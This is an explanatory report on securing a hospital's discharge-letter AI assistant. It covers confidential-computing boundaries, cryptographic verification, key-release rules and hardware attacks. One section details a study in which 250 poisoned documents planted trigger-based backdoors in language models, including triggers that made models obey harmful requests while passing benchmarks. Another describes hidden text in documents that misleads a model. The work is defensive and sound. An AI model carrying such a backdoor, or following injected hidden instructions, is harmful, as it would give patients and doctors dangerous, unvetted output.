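It is still very slow. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a 16-core CPU. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and MiniMax-M2.7 is more than 1,800 times as large. One of GPT-2's twelve blocks took 9.6 seconds at a length of 64 tokens and 65.55 seconds at 512, where BOLT took 225.7 seconds. If these are times for one new token, as their description suggests, all twelve blocks would take about two minutes per token at the shorter length and 13 minutes at the longer one.

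Zhang and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol and leave integrity out of scope, so the hospital would not notice if the server switched to another model.

Zero-knowledge proofs supply that missing evidence, and the time they take depends on whether the proof covers one pass through the model or a whole generated text. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, re-ran several published provers on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. With zkLLM, proving a single layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on a 2,048-token prompt took 47.8 seconds, or about 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers, and that pass yields only the next token. DeepProve can prove a whole generated text at once. For a 270-million-parameter model with a 64-token prompt and a 512-token reply, it took 1,319 seconds, or about 22 minutes. Checking such a proof took about four seconds. Proving failed for a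 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried.

The company Attestable reports a much better figure of 53 tokens proved per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100. Xia and colleagues list this result but note that it comes from a vendor's blog post without peer review. If others can reproduce it, the case for proofs would be much stronger, so a designer should look for a replication before ruling them out.

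Xia and colleagues also found that a proof can cover less than its name suggests. In the version of zkLLM they modified, the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone had altered the weights. A hospital that wants to know which model wrote a letter should therefore ask for a test showing that the proof fails when the model is changed.

| Method | Who must be trusted | What the user can check | Model and length | Measured cost |
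|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on one H100 (Biderman and colleagues) | AMD and NVIDIA; in this prototype also Microsoft's Azure cloud | Which machine image and GPU ran | 32 billion parameters; 256 tokens in, 48 out | 0.3% of throughput, plus 2–6 s per chat |
| TEE on four B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | Intel and NVIDIA | Which software and GPUs ran | 229 billion; mostly generation | About 1.5% of throughput |
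| Homomorphic encryption with two-party computation (Zhang and colleagues) | The server, to follow the protocol | Nothing | 124 million; 64 to 512 tokens | 9.6 to 65.55 s for one block of twelve |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one pass (Xia and colleagues) | The provider, to keep the prompt secret | That the committed model computed the result | 7 billion; 2,048 tokens | About 25.5 minutes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole text (Xia and colleagues) | The provider, to keep the prompt secret | That the committed model computed the text | 270 million; 64 tokens in, 512 out | 1,319 s |

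The hospital's case has three parties, which counts against the cryptographic methods even apart from their overhead. CryptoGen's server holds the weights in readable form, so if the company rents that server, the cloud operator can copy the adapter. A zero-knowledge prover needs both the weights and the prompt, so the operator of a rented machine could read both unless the prover ran in a TEE.

The company should therefore choose a TEE for letters written every day with a model large enough to be useful. Proofs may still serve as spot checks. Xia and colleagues describe a scheme in which the provider commits to its intermediate results as it works and later proves only a random sample of them, although nobody has yet settled how small that sample can be.

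### Placing the components

A component belongs inside the boundary if it handles readable secrets, or if the operator could do harm by changing it. The designer can follow one letter through the system and check each component it reaches against both criteria.

The program that decrypts the record belongs inside the protected environment, because the record first becomes readable there. The tokeniser, which splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number, runs next and also belongs inside. Token numbers need as much protection as the text, because anyone can download an open-weight model's tokeniser and turn the numbers back into words.

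The open model's weights are public, but the company's adapter is not, and the multiplication combines both with the patient's data. The whole model therefore runs inside the protected environment, which also holds its KV cache.

The retrieval index, which lets the assistant find guidelines by meaning, is easy to put in the wrong place because the search queries can be sensitive even though the guidelines are hardly secret. The operator of an outside index could read a query such as "warfarin dose in kidney failure" and work out what is wrong with the patient. It is safer to load a copy of the index into the TEE and search it there. The original documents can stay outside if something inside the TEE checks their signatures on arrival.

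Filters that examine the draft also go inside. They read the patient's data, and the operator could switch off a filter that ran outside. (How many errors they catch is a separate question.)

Many credentials, by contrast, are best kept outside both the TEE and the operator's systems. The assistant can send one letter to one practice without having the password to the hospital's mail system. The hospital can keep the password on its own mail server and give the assistant a short-lived permit for that letter.

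The load balancer, the storage for encrypted files and the programs that launch the virtual machine stay outside the TEE. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the operator runs these components, and the TEE communicates with them only through one predefined tunnel. Usage counts for billing may leave the TEE, but error messages that quote the record may not.

### Why a smaller boundary is easier to trust

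The simplest method is to put the entire service into one confidential virtual machine. Existing software then runs with few changes, but everything in the machine can read the patient's record. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this includes the Linux kernel, container software, base images and libraries such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of them can expose the secrets, and encrypted memory doesn't help because the flawed program runs inside the confidential virtual machine.

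An attacker may not need a login to exploit a program in the TEE. When the program looks up a network address, it has to process an answer from a machine the operator controls, and a malformed answer could exploit a bug in the code that reads it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the service needs.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a much smaller boundary. A "loader" runs in its own virtual machine. It accepts encrypted data, decrypts it, passes it to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip), and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference server, which changes often, stays on the untrusted side and handles only ciphertext. The server interacts with the loader as if it were an accelerator. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is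 meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

Anthropic's engineers can therefore change the scheduler every week without a new security review of the loader. But people must also trust the reviewers and the build server, because a malicious program with a valid signature could leak the data. They must also trust the server that receives a user's request, which decrypts the request and converts it into tokens before it reaches the loader. Anthropic calls this server's security equally important but does not describe it.

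The loader as it stands would also not solve the hospital's problem. Some accelerators lack full support for confidential computing, so Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. That may be reasonable for a company worried mainly about outside thieves, but the hospital's register lists the cloud administrator, who may control the hypervisor, as an adversary.

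For the hospital assistant, a reasonable compromise is a confidential virtual machine and a confidential GPU that hold only the decryption program, tokeniser, model, index and filters. Outsiders write some of the incoming files, so the company could convert referral letters to plain text in a second confidential virtual machine that holds no keys for the model. A bug in the converter would then expose the letter it was reading but not the adapter.

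### A boundary through the middle of the model

A designer can also split the model. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt, the reply and the KV cache in a confidential virtual machine that the client controls, while ordinary GPUs multiply by the weights. This would suit a hospital that does not want even the company's code to see its records.

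The method, called Talaria, uses a random mask M to hide data from the GPU. Let E be a matrix of intermediate values with d columns and W the company's d × d weight matrix. The protected machine needs EW but must not reveal E to the GPU, so it sends E + M and gets back EW + MW. To be able to remove MW without access to W, it builds each mask as M = AB, where A is a secret matrix generated anew for every token and B is a fixed matrix with m rows that the GPU also has. The GPU computes BW in advance. The protected machine subtracts A(BW), which equals MW, and is left with EW.

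The number of rows m must be smaller than d, or the client could calculate W from B and BW. But this same condition appears to weaken the mask. If B has fewer rows than columns, there is a non-zero matrix N for which BN = 0. The GPU's owner knows B and can find N, and then

(E + AB)N = EN.

The mask is gone, but part of E remains. In the first layer, where E comes directly from the words of the prompt, that part might be enough to identify them. Huang and colleagues report that known attacks recovered only 1.34% of tokens on average, compared with over 97.5% without the mask. These results settle the question only if one of those attacks used N. A hospital should have a cryptographer resolve it before relying on the scheme.

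### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks to such a system into systemic and introduced risks. Systemic risks come from flaws in components that everyone buys, such as the processor's memory isolation or the GPU's firmware. The company can do little about these except watch for announcements and install patches quickly. Introduced risks come from the company's own design, code and settings, and it can find them through reviews and simulated attacks. The distinction is useful because an introduced risk can compromise the system even when the hardware has no flaws.

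The rule for releasing the adapter's key is a good example. A sound rule might be:

release the key ⇔ signature valid ∧ nonce fresh ∧ measurement on the approved list ∧ debug mode off ∧ firmware up to date

Suppose an engineer, to avoid updating the approved list after every build, changes the rule so that any genuine TEE gets the key. The operator can then write a short program that prints any key it receives, and run it in a genuine TEE. The attestation is valid and the hardware works correctly, but the operator can use the printed key to decrypt the adapter.

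Dropping the debug check is just as damaging. Debug mode lets an engineer, and therefore the operator, look into a running TEE. The measurement can still match when the operator starts the approved image in this mode, because the image has not changed. The attestation reports that debug mode is on, but this helps only if the key service checks for it. Engineers may be tempted to skip the check because confidential mode disables ordinary profiling tools. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on the GPU's debug mode to time individual launches, and an engineer investigating slow letters might do the same on a live machine.

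An approved list can also contain too many measurements. If the company fixes a security hole but leaves the old version's measurement on the list, an attacker can start the old version, break into it and collect the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Every security update should therefore include removing old measurements from the list.

### Where the key service runs

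Even a well-designed access rule gives no protection if an unauthorized person can edit it. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over a model owner's administrator account with a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds a line to the key policy granting themselves access, and decrypts the weights without accessing the TEE.

The key service can run in one of three places. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider can access it, so it offers little protection if the company distrusts the provider. Running the service on the company's own machine removes that danger, but the company then has to secure the connection and write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake could let in a fake TEE. The service can also run inside a TEE, where the key is created and stays. This is hard to operate because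 some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a restart could erase the key.

The hospital's register lists the cloud operator as an adversary, so the company should run the key service where the operator cannot access it. The company should also log every key release and follow up on any that occurs when no machine has restarted. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs the key.

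### From source code to measurement

The approved list contains hashes, and the hospital cannot tell from a hash what a program does. Someone has to read the source code and then show that this source produced the program with that hash. Biderman and colleagues ran into this problem with their prototype because Azure's virtual machine contained closed-source code. A client could check the machine's measurement but still had to trust Azure.

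A reproducible build lets the hospital link the measurement to the source code. The company publishes the code and build instructions, the hospital's auditor builds the program independently, and the two compare the results. If they match bit for bit, the hospital knows that the measurement belongs to the code its auditor read, no matter who built the copy that runs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that compiling the program, building the container image, and packaging it for the TEE must all be reproducible. A single timestamp in the container image changes the hash and makes the comparison fail. A team that cannot make all three stages reproducible can use tools that compare the finished program with the source, or adopt a ready-made program that a trusted outside group has checked.

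The method catches a builder who slips in extra code, but not a fault that both builders share. If the company and the auditor download the same tampered compiler, they will produce identical compromised programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a 2016 talk showing that some build tools for Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

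### Attacks on the hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed physical access among the systemic risks in June 2025. That autumn, academic researchers demonstrated the risk with three published attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory modules. The parts cost less than $1,000.

The attacks work because these processors, to save time, encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secret attestation keys from Intel processors by recording these patterns while the processors signed attestations. TEE.fail did this on current servers with Intel TDX. On AMD SEV-SNP, it extracted signing keys that software inside the virtual machine was using, not the processor's attestation key. With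 a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign an attestation for a machine that has no protection. In the hospital's case, the doctor's client would find the signature valid and encrypt the patient's record for the attacker.

The attacker needs to control the host's software and open the server to install the board, which a technician at the data centre might be able to do but a remote hacker cannot. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside what their products are designed to stop. Huang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, as well as side channels, and call this standard practice for confidential virtual machines.

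A designer therefore has to treat physical security as a separate control. The company can choose an operator that supervises access to its servers and allows outside audits. It can also accept attestations only from a list of known machines, so that a key stolen from a server not on the list is useless. Neither measure helps if the operator itself is dishonest and attacks the machine that runs the assistant.

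### Traffic patterns and outages

Someone who cannot read an encrypted message can still see how long it is and when it is sent. If the assistant sends its draft word by word, the sizes and timing of the packets form a pattern. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses such patterns to guess the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model. An observer of the hospital's traffic might recognise letters about cancer without decrypting them.

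This is fairly easy to prevent with discharge letters, because no doctor needs to watch the words appear. The service can finish the letter, pad it to one of a few fixed sizes and send it in one piece. The time taken to write the letter still hints at its length, unless the service sends replies at fixed intervals. The company should also keep a separate prompt cache for each hospital, because with a shared cache, an unusually fast reply could reveal that another hospital had recently sent the same text.

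Neither a TEE nor cryptography guarantees availability. Key release adds a point of failure to a TEE, because a machine that restarts while the key service is down cannot decrypt its model. In CryptoGen, the hospital's client has to take part in producing every token, so a lost connection leaves the letter unfinished. The hospital needs a way to write letters without the assistant, and staff should practise it before the first outage.

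### Secrets that should not depend on the TEE alone

A designer can test the plan by assuming that somebody has read the TEE's entire memory for one day. That person would have the adapter, every record that arrived that day, and anything else the designer chose to put in the TEE.

The model does not need the patient's name and address. It can draft the letter for "Patient A", and the hospital's client can insert the real details afterwards. Someone who broke into the data centre would then get medical histories without names, which would be less harmful, although a rare disease or an unusual date may still identify someone. The mail password and the key the hospital uses to sign its letters can also stay on the hospital's own machines. Otherwise, the thief could send convincing letters in the hospital's name.

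Each session should use new encryption keys, as in the prototype by Biderman and colleagues, so that a key stolen today cannot decrypt traffic recorded last month. The master key, which encrypts the keys for individual model files, should stay in the key service, and each TEE should receive only the key for its own file.

The adapter is harder to protect, because it must be readable wherever the model runs and the company cannot revoke it after a theft. If its theft would be only a nuisance, a TEE with a supervised operator is enough. If its theft would ruin the company, or if the fine-tuning letters came from real patients whose details might be extracted from the adapter, the company should run the model on machines in a room it controls and use the TEE there as an extra layer.

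## Checking the data and models that enter the system

A TEE protects a poisoned adapter just as well as a sound one, so the company has to check every file before loading it. The file may differ from the one that somebody approved, which is a failure of integrity, or it may be the approved file but nobody should have approved it, which is a failure of quality.

Integrity is the easier of the two to check. When the company approves a file, it records the file's hash, and the loading program later recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. The company should get the original hash by a separate route, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature removes this weakness. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, so the check is as reliable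 as the publisher's protection of the private key. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes two tools for this: Sigstore, which issues signing credentials and keeps a public log of signatures, and the Model Signing project, which signs model files.

Anyone can compute a hash of a forged letter, and a careless supplier can sign one, so the company needs to check a file's quality separately. The less the company can see of how the file was made, the harder these checks become.

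### The base model's training data

Of the data that enters the system, the company can inspect the base model's training text the least. Others collected it, largely from the public web, and many publishers of open-weight models do not release it. The company therefore needs to know how much bad text it takes to harm a model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as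 a particular phrase.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

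Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' text. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase above 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

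An attacker could probably place that many. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is about 0.27% of a commonly used training set. The 0.27% is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough here.

The result is less alarming for the hospital than it sounds, because gibberish is harmless and easy to notice. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Recommending a tenfold dose for patients with kidney disease is a more complicated behavior, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether such behaviors need more documents. They got a similar result when the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier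 findings on this inconclusive. They also did not test any model close in size to the 229-billion-parameter model in the speed tests above.

### The base model

The base model's integrity is straightforward to check. The company should hash the weights, tokeniser and configuration files, since a change to any of them can change the output. It should also avoid older file formats that can run code when opened. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI can serve each other, suggests publishing the hashes of open-weight models in a public, unchangeable record so that users can confirm their copy is unmodified.

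Judging the quality of an unmodified copy is much harder. Ten months after the poisoning study, Allen and colleagues still knew of no generally effective way to detect a backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

Behavioural tests can miss a backdoor that responds only to a specific trigger. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The models still refused when the input contained no trigger or a similar but different one, so a tester who guessed nearly the right phrase would have found nothing. The models' scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

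A test is more likely to expose a backdoor if the trigger has a meaning the tester can anticipate. The company could have a program generate a fictional patient record for every combination of, say, 300 diagnoses and 200 drugs, let the assistant write the 60,000 letters, and compare the doses automatically. This would very likely expose a backdoor triggered by kidney disease together with a blood thinner, but it would miss one triggered by a meaningless string of characters or by three conditions at once.

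The company's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor in the base model. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three cases and drew no rule from them. The company's LoRA adapter also leaves the original weights unchanged and only adds to them. It seems safer to assume that a backdoor in the base model will survive fine-tuning, and to choose a publisher that documents its data and would suffer if a backdoor were found.

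### Fine-tuning letters and adapters

The company has more control over its fine-tuning letters, but so does an attacker, because the set contains far fewer clean documents. Souly and colleagues varied the number of clean examples in their fine-tuning experiment from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The company therefore cannot expect to offset a supplier's forgeries by buying more good letters.

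The company can limit how many letters it takes from each source. If no clinic may contribute more than 50, an attacker who needs 250 has to control five clinics. This works only if the company knows who wrote each letter. A reseller that bundles letters from many clinics could invent the names of all five.

Filters help in a similar way. A filter that removes nine out of ten poisoned letters would leave 25 of 250, well below 100, the number at which the attack failed in the pretraining experiments. An attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 letters instead, but that takes ten times the work, and 2,500 similar letters are easier to notice.

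The filter's criteria matter more than its strictness. The documents in the poisoning study would be easy to catch, because few genuine texts end in random tokens. A fluent letter with one wrong dose looks normal, and a filter can find it only by comparing the dose with a drug reference. Souly and colleagues also mention a 2025 attack that makes a model learn a bad response that never appears in its training text, so a filter searching for that response would find nothing to remove.

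People can also read a random sample. Suppose the attacker has planted k letters, the company reads a share r of all letters, and a reader recognises a poisoned letter with probability q. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − rq)^k.

If 250 letters are planted, a 1% sample has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^250) of containing at least one of them. The chance of detecting one is that high only if the reader recognises every forgery. If the reader recognises only one in ten, it falls to about 22% (1 − 0.999^250).

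| Planted letters | Share read | Reader recognises all | Reader recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1% | 92% | 22% |
| 250 | 12% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 5% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

If the company has 20,000 letters, 12% is 2,400, or about three weeks' work at three minutes a letter. The same method is impractical for the base model's training text, because reading just 1% of its 260 billion tokens would take one person about 65 years of full-time work.

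The formula also assumes that the reader recognises each forgery independently, which can overstate the chance of detection. If an attacker writes all the forgeries from one template, a reader will tend to recognise or miss them together. In the worst case, a reader who misses the first forgery misses them all. The chance of detection with a 1% sample is then the 92% chance that the sample includes a forgery times the 10% chance that the reader recognises it, or about 9%. Reading every letter would raise this only to 10%. A second reader with different knowledge, such as a pharmacist working after a doctor, would help more than a larger sample.

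If the company buys a finished adapter, it cannot read the letters used to train it, so it is in the same position as with the base model. The model computes W + BA, so the same adapter can also behave differently on a new version of W. The company should therefore approve the hashes of the adapter and the base model as a pair, and repeat its tests when either file changes.

### Tracing an adapter back to its letters

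Suppose the company, having checked its letters, removes the patients' names, drops the short letters, fine-tunes a model on the rest and tests it. Someone could swap a file between any two of these steps. Provenance, a record of where each file came from and what was done to it, can reveal the swap if the record links each step to the one before.

Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, does this with chained attestations. Each step runs in a TEE. A program there hashes everything that goes into the step and everything that comes out, and records the settings and the measured software. The TEE then signs the record:

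record 2 = Sign(input hashes, output hashes, settings, software, hash of record 1).

Because record 2 contains the hash of record 1, nobody can alter the first without breaking the link to the second. Atlas stores the records in a log that accepts additions but reveals any later change. Before a step uses a file, a verifier checks the signatures and that the file's hash matches the approved one. It then confirms that the earlier step ran as expected and follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. If an administrator at the cloud operator replaced the cleaned letters overnight, their hash would no longer match the approved one. If somebody skipped the tests, the record of those tests would be missing.

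Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests. They fine-tuned only BERT, a small older language model, and a text-ranking model built on base models of about 2 billion parameters. They note that support for attesting GPUs was still limited when they wrote, and that the prototype cannot yet coordinate several TEEs that train one model together. They leave checks of a model's behaviour, such as its resistance to backdoors, for future work.

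Atlas also relies on its log service to hold the right approved hashes, so if a supplier forged letters before the first attested step, they would pass every check in the chain.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) proposes linking the stages of a pipeline with cryptographic proofs instead of relying on a TEE. At each stage, the company publishes a commitment to its data or model. The commitment reveals nothing about the content, and the company cannot later claim that it committed to something different. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the stage produced its committed output from its committed input.

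Nobody has built the whole chain of proofs, and Balan and colleagues identify two gaps in it. The first is between raw data and training data. A clinic may sign 40,000 letters and the company may prove that it trained on 20,000, but without a proof of the selection and cleaning in between, those 20,000 could include letters the clinic never wrote. The second gap is between training and use. A proof of training shows that the agreed process produced some model, and a proof of inference shows that some model produced the reply, but these may be different models unless both proofs refer to the same committed weights. The two kinds of proof often round numbers differently, which makes them awkward to link. Balan and colleagues know of one system, ZKAudit, that links them.

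Even an unbroken chain would not make the adapter trustworthy. Allen and colleagues call it a common misconception about blockchains that recording a model's history makes the model trustworthy. They point out that anyone can write a false history into a permanent record, and that even a true list of the training data does not determine how the model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment matter too. They add that training usually involves too much randomness for anyone to repeat it and get exactly the same weights. Replaying short stretches of a run, as described below, partly addresses this last objection but not the others.

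A recorded history is still useful, mainly for correcting mistakes. If a pharmacist finds that one supplier's letters contain wrong doses, the company can look up which adapters were trained on them, withdraw those adapters and train new ones without that supplier's data. Retraining an adapter costs much less than retraining a base model.

### Letters that nobody may read

All these content checks require someone to read the letters. Suppose instead that ten hospitals want to improve the adapter with their own patients' letters, without showing the letters to the company or to each other.

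One method is federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the adapter on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the company averages. Because these changes can reveal something about the patients, the hospitals may add secure aggregation, which lets the company see only the sum. For example, three hospitals might have changes of 2, 3 and 40 to one weight. They agree on masks that add up to zero, such as 7, 20 and −27, and send 9, 23 and 13. The company gets the correct sum, 45, but cannot see that one hospital's change was extreme, which is what it would look for when checking for poisoning. Allen and colleagues warn that federated learning does not ensure the integrity of the data or the computation, and that a malicious participant can insert a backdoor.

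The hospitals prefer to pool the letters in a TEE. Each hospital's client checks the TEE's attestation before sending its letters in encrypted form. The TEE releases only the finished adapter and a signed statement of who contributed and how the training ran. The checks can also run in the TEE, where a program can remove duplicates, limit the number of letters per hospital, compare doses with a drug reference and test the new adapter on fictional patients.

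Nobody at the company is allowed to read a letter that the program flags, so the TEE could send it back to the hospital that supplied it, where a doctor may read it. A dishonest hospital would declare its own forgeries genuine, so the company should also receive the number of flagged letters from each hospital and exclude hospitals with too many. It should receive only these counts, because a free-text error report could quote a patient's record. Pooling also has the usual drawbacks of a TEE, which are a moderate slowdown and side channels.

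A second approach is to prove a property of the data without revealing them. Balan and colleagues suggest that participants commit to their data and prove, for example, that certain values lie within agreed bounds. A hospital could prove that none of its letters gives more than 15 mg of warfarin a day. The proof would rule out a forged dose of 50 mg, but not a forged dose of 10 mg in place of 5 mg. Someone also has to express the property as a calculation in advance, which is hard to do for a pharmacist's judgement that a dose looks odd. Balan and colleagues report that audits with ZKAudit cost from $108 for a check on copyrighted material to $8,456 for the most thorough kind.

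Auditable fine-tuning addresses a different risk, that the party running the training cheats. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system in which a client gives its data and settings to a provider, which trains on ordinary GPUs at nearly full speed. AFTune divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The provider saves the numerical values at the edges of each block and sends the client their hashes. Afterwards the client picks blocks at random, and a TEE recomputes them and checks that the results agree with the saved values within a small tolerance. A TEE with little memory can do this because each block is short and starts from saved values.

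The sampling formula applies here too. If the provider falsified 1% of the blocks, checking 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. But a provider that quietly changes some weights partway through may need to falsify only a few blocks. If only one of 10,000 blocks were false, the same 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues rely on repeated audits to raise these odds. A buyer should also ask how large a change could go undetected within the tolerance.

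AFTune would confirm that the provider used the agreed letters, even if some of them were forged. It is also designed to hide the provider's weights from the client, but not the client's letters from the provider, who trains on them outside the TEE. That rules it out for the ten hospitals, which list the cloud administrator as an adversary. Their most practical choice is to pool the letters in a TEE, adding proofs of a few simple properties if a hospital does not want to rely on the hardware alone. AFTune fits a case where the letters are fictional and the company only wants to check that it got the training it paid for.

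### Software packages

The program that runs the model depends on hundreds of software packages, and an attacker who controls one of them can bypass every check on the letters. The usual way to track these packages is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials extends this list to the model. When someone reports a flaw in a package, the company can search the list and find out within minutes whether it is affected.

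This works only if the list is complete. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting with twelve participants from six US government agencies. The participants complained that different tools still produce different lists for the same software, and that the lists often lack detail on indirect dependencies (packages that other packages need). Some vendors supplied only partial lists or refused to supply any. One participant reported that newly found flaws can take months to reach the official databases, so a scan may miss them until then. These are impressions from a small anonymous group, not measurements, but a company can check whether tools disagree by running two on its own program and comparing the lists.

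To check integrity, the company can pin the exact version and hash of every package, so that a build fails if a file has changed. Quality is harder to check, as the attack on XZ Utils showed in 2024. The attacker contributed useful work to this widely used compression library for years, became a maintainer and then added a backdoor. Confirming who had published the release would not have helped, because it came from a real maintainer. A reproducible build of the TEE image would not have helped either, because it misses faults that both builders share. The participants at the meeting similarly said that a vendor can certify that it follows secure practices and still produce dangerous software.

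One inexpensive precaution is to wait before installing new releases. Hamer and colleagues mention a setting in the package manager pnpm that blocks any release younger than a chosen age, from a day to several weeks, so that others have time to discover a bad one. This would not have stopped an attacker as patient as the one behind the XZ Utils backdoor unless someone had noticed the backdoor within that time. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the company needs a rule for letting urgent ones through. Removing packages that the assistant doesn't need is another precaution, and it doesn't delay fixes.

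### Retrieval documents

An attacker may need hundreds of documents to poison a model, but can poison a document store by altering a single guideline. A 1% sample would have a 1% chance of including that guideline. Someone therefore has to review every addition and change, which is feasible because a hospital uses perhaps a few thousand guidelines and changes only some of them each month.

The hospital should first decide who may add documents. Different people should be allowed to propose and approve changes, and neither the assistant nor the company's developers should be allowed to do either. Many guidelines will arrive automatically from medical societies or health authorities. A signature shows that a document came from the stated source, but Allen and colleagues note that a trusted source can still contain planted content, for example where its users can post text. The hospital should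 therefore approve individual documents rather than whole websites.

Reviewers should also read the plain text that will go into the index, because a document can contain text that people cannot see on the page. Allen and colleagues give the example of a PDF bank statement with hidden text that makes a model read a higher balance than a person sees. A guideline could contain a hidden dose or instruction in the same way. The reviewer's copy should mark all changes since the last version, and a program can highlight every changed number next to a unit such as "mg". After approval, the hospital signs the plain text, and the TEE accepts only the signed text.

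A guideline that was right when the pharmacist approved it can become wrong when new evidence appears, so each document should have a date by which somebody must review it again. If that date passes without a review, the assistant should stop using the document and tell the doctor that it has. Otherwise, the doctor might not realize that the letter could lack a warning.

When the hospital has to withdraw a guideline at once, it has to remove the text from the store, the search index and every running TEE. It also needs to know which patients an error in the guideline may have affected. If the service records which version of each guideline it used for each letter, and keeps that record encrypted for the hospital, staff can find the affected letters and correct them.

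The cloud operator could undo the removal without breaking any encryption. Allen and colleagues describe rollback attacks, in which an operator interrupts a TEE and restarts it from an earlier saved state. The old index still has a valid signature from the hospital, so the TEE would accept it and retrieve the withdrawn guideline. Researchers have built systems in which TEEs on several machines jointly track the latest state, but these are hard to integrate correctly and can slow a service down. The hospital has a simpler option because its own client takes part in every request. It can number each version of the index, include the number in the signed data, and have the client send the current number with each encrypted record. If the index in the TEE has a lower number, the TEE does not write the letter.

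## Controlling what the system says

The assistant can write a faulty letter even when its adapter is sound and its guidelines are up to date. It may state a wrong dose or write something harmful, such as advice on misusing a drug. It may mention a patient's psychiatric history to a reader who has no right to see it. Months later, the hospital and the company may disagree about whether the model or a doctor wrote a particular sentence.

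Each problem needs its own test. A checker can find a false statement only by comparing the letter with the patient's record, but a classifier can often recognise harmful content from the text alone. Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who reads it. Resolving a dispute about the letter's origin depends on evidence that somebody saved when the assistant wrote it.

### False statements

Estimates of how often clinical summaries contain errors depend heavily on what researchers count. In a Dutch academic hospital, reviewers compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a language model and one by a physician. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports no significant difference in correctness, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Williams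 and colleagues, who found an average of 2.91 errors in language models' summaries and 1.82 in physicians'. It also cites Asgari and colleagues, whose clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that about 44% of those hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

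The checker's design should depend on the kinds of errors the model makes. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese general hospital, lists 19 hallucinations, including a group of 12 that were mostly outdated values presented as current. A checker that only checks whether a dose appears somewhere in the record would approve last month's dose, so it has to find the latest entry.
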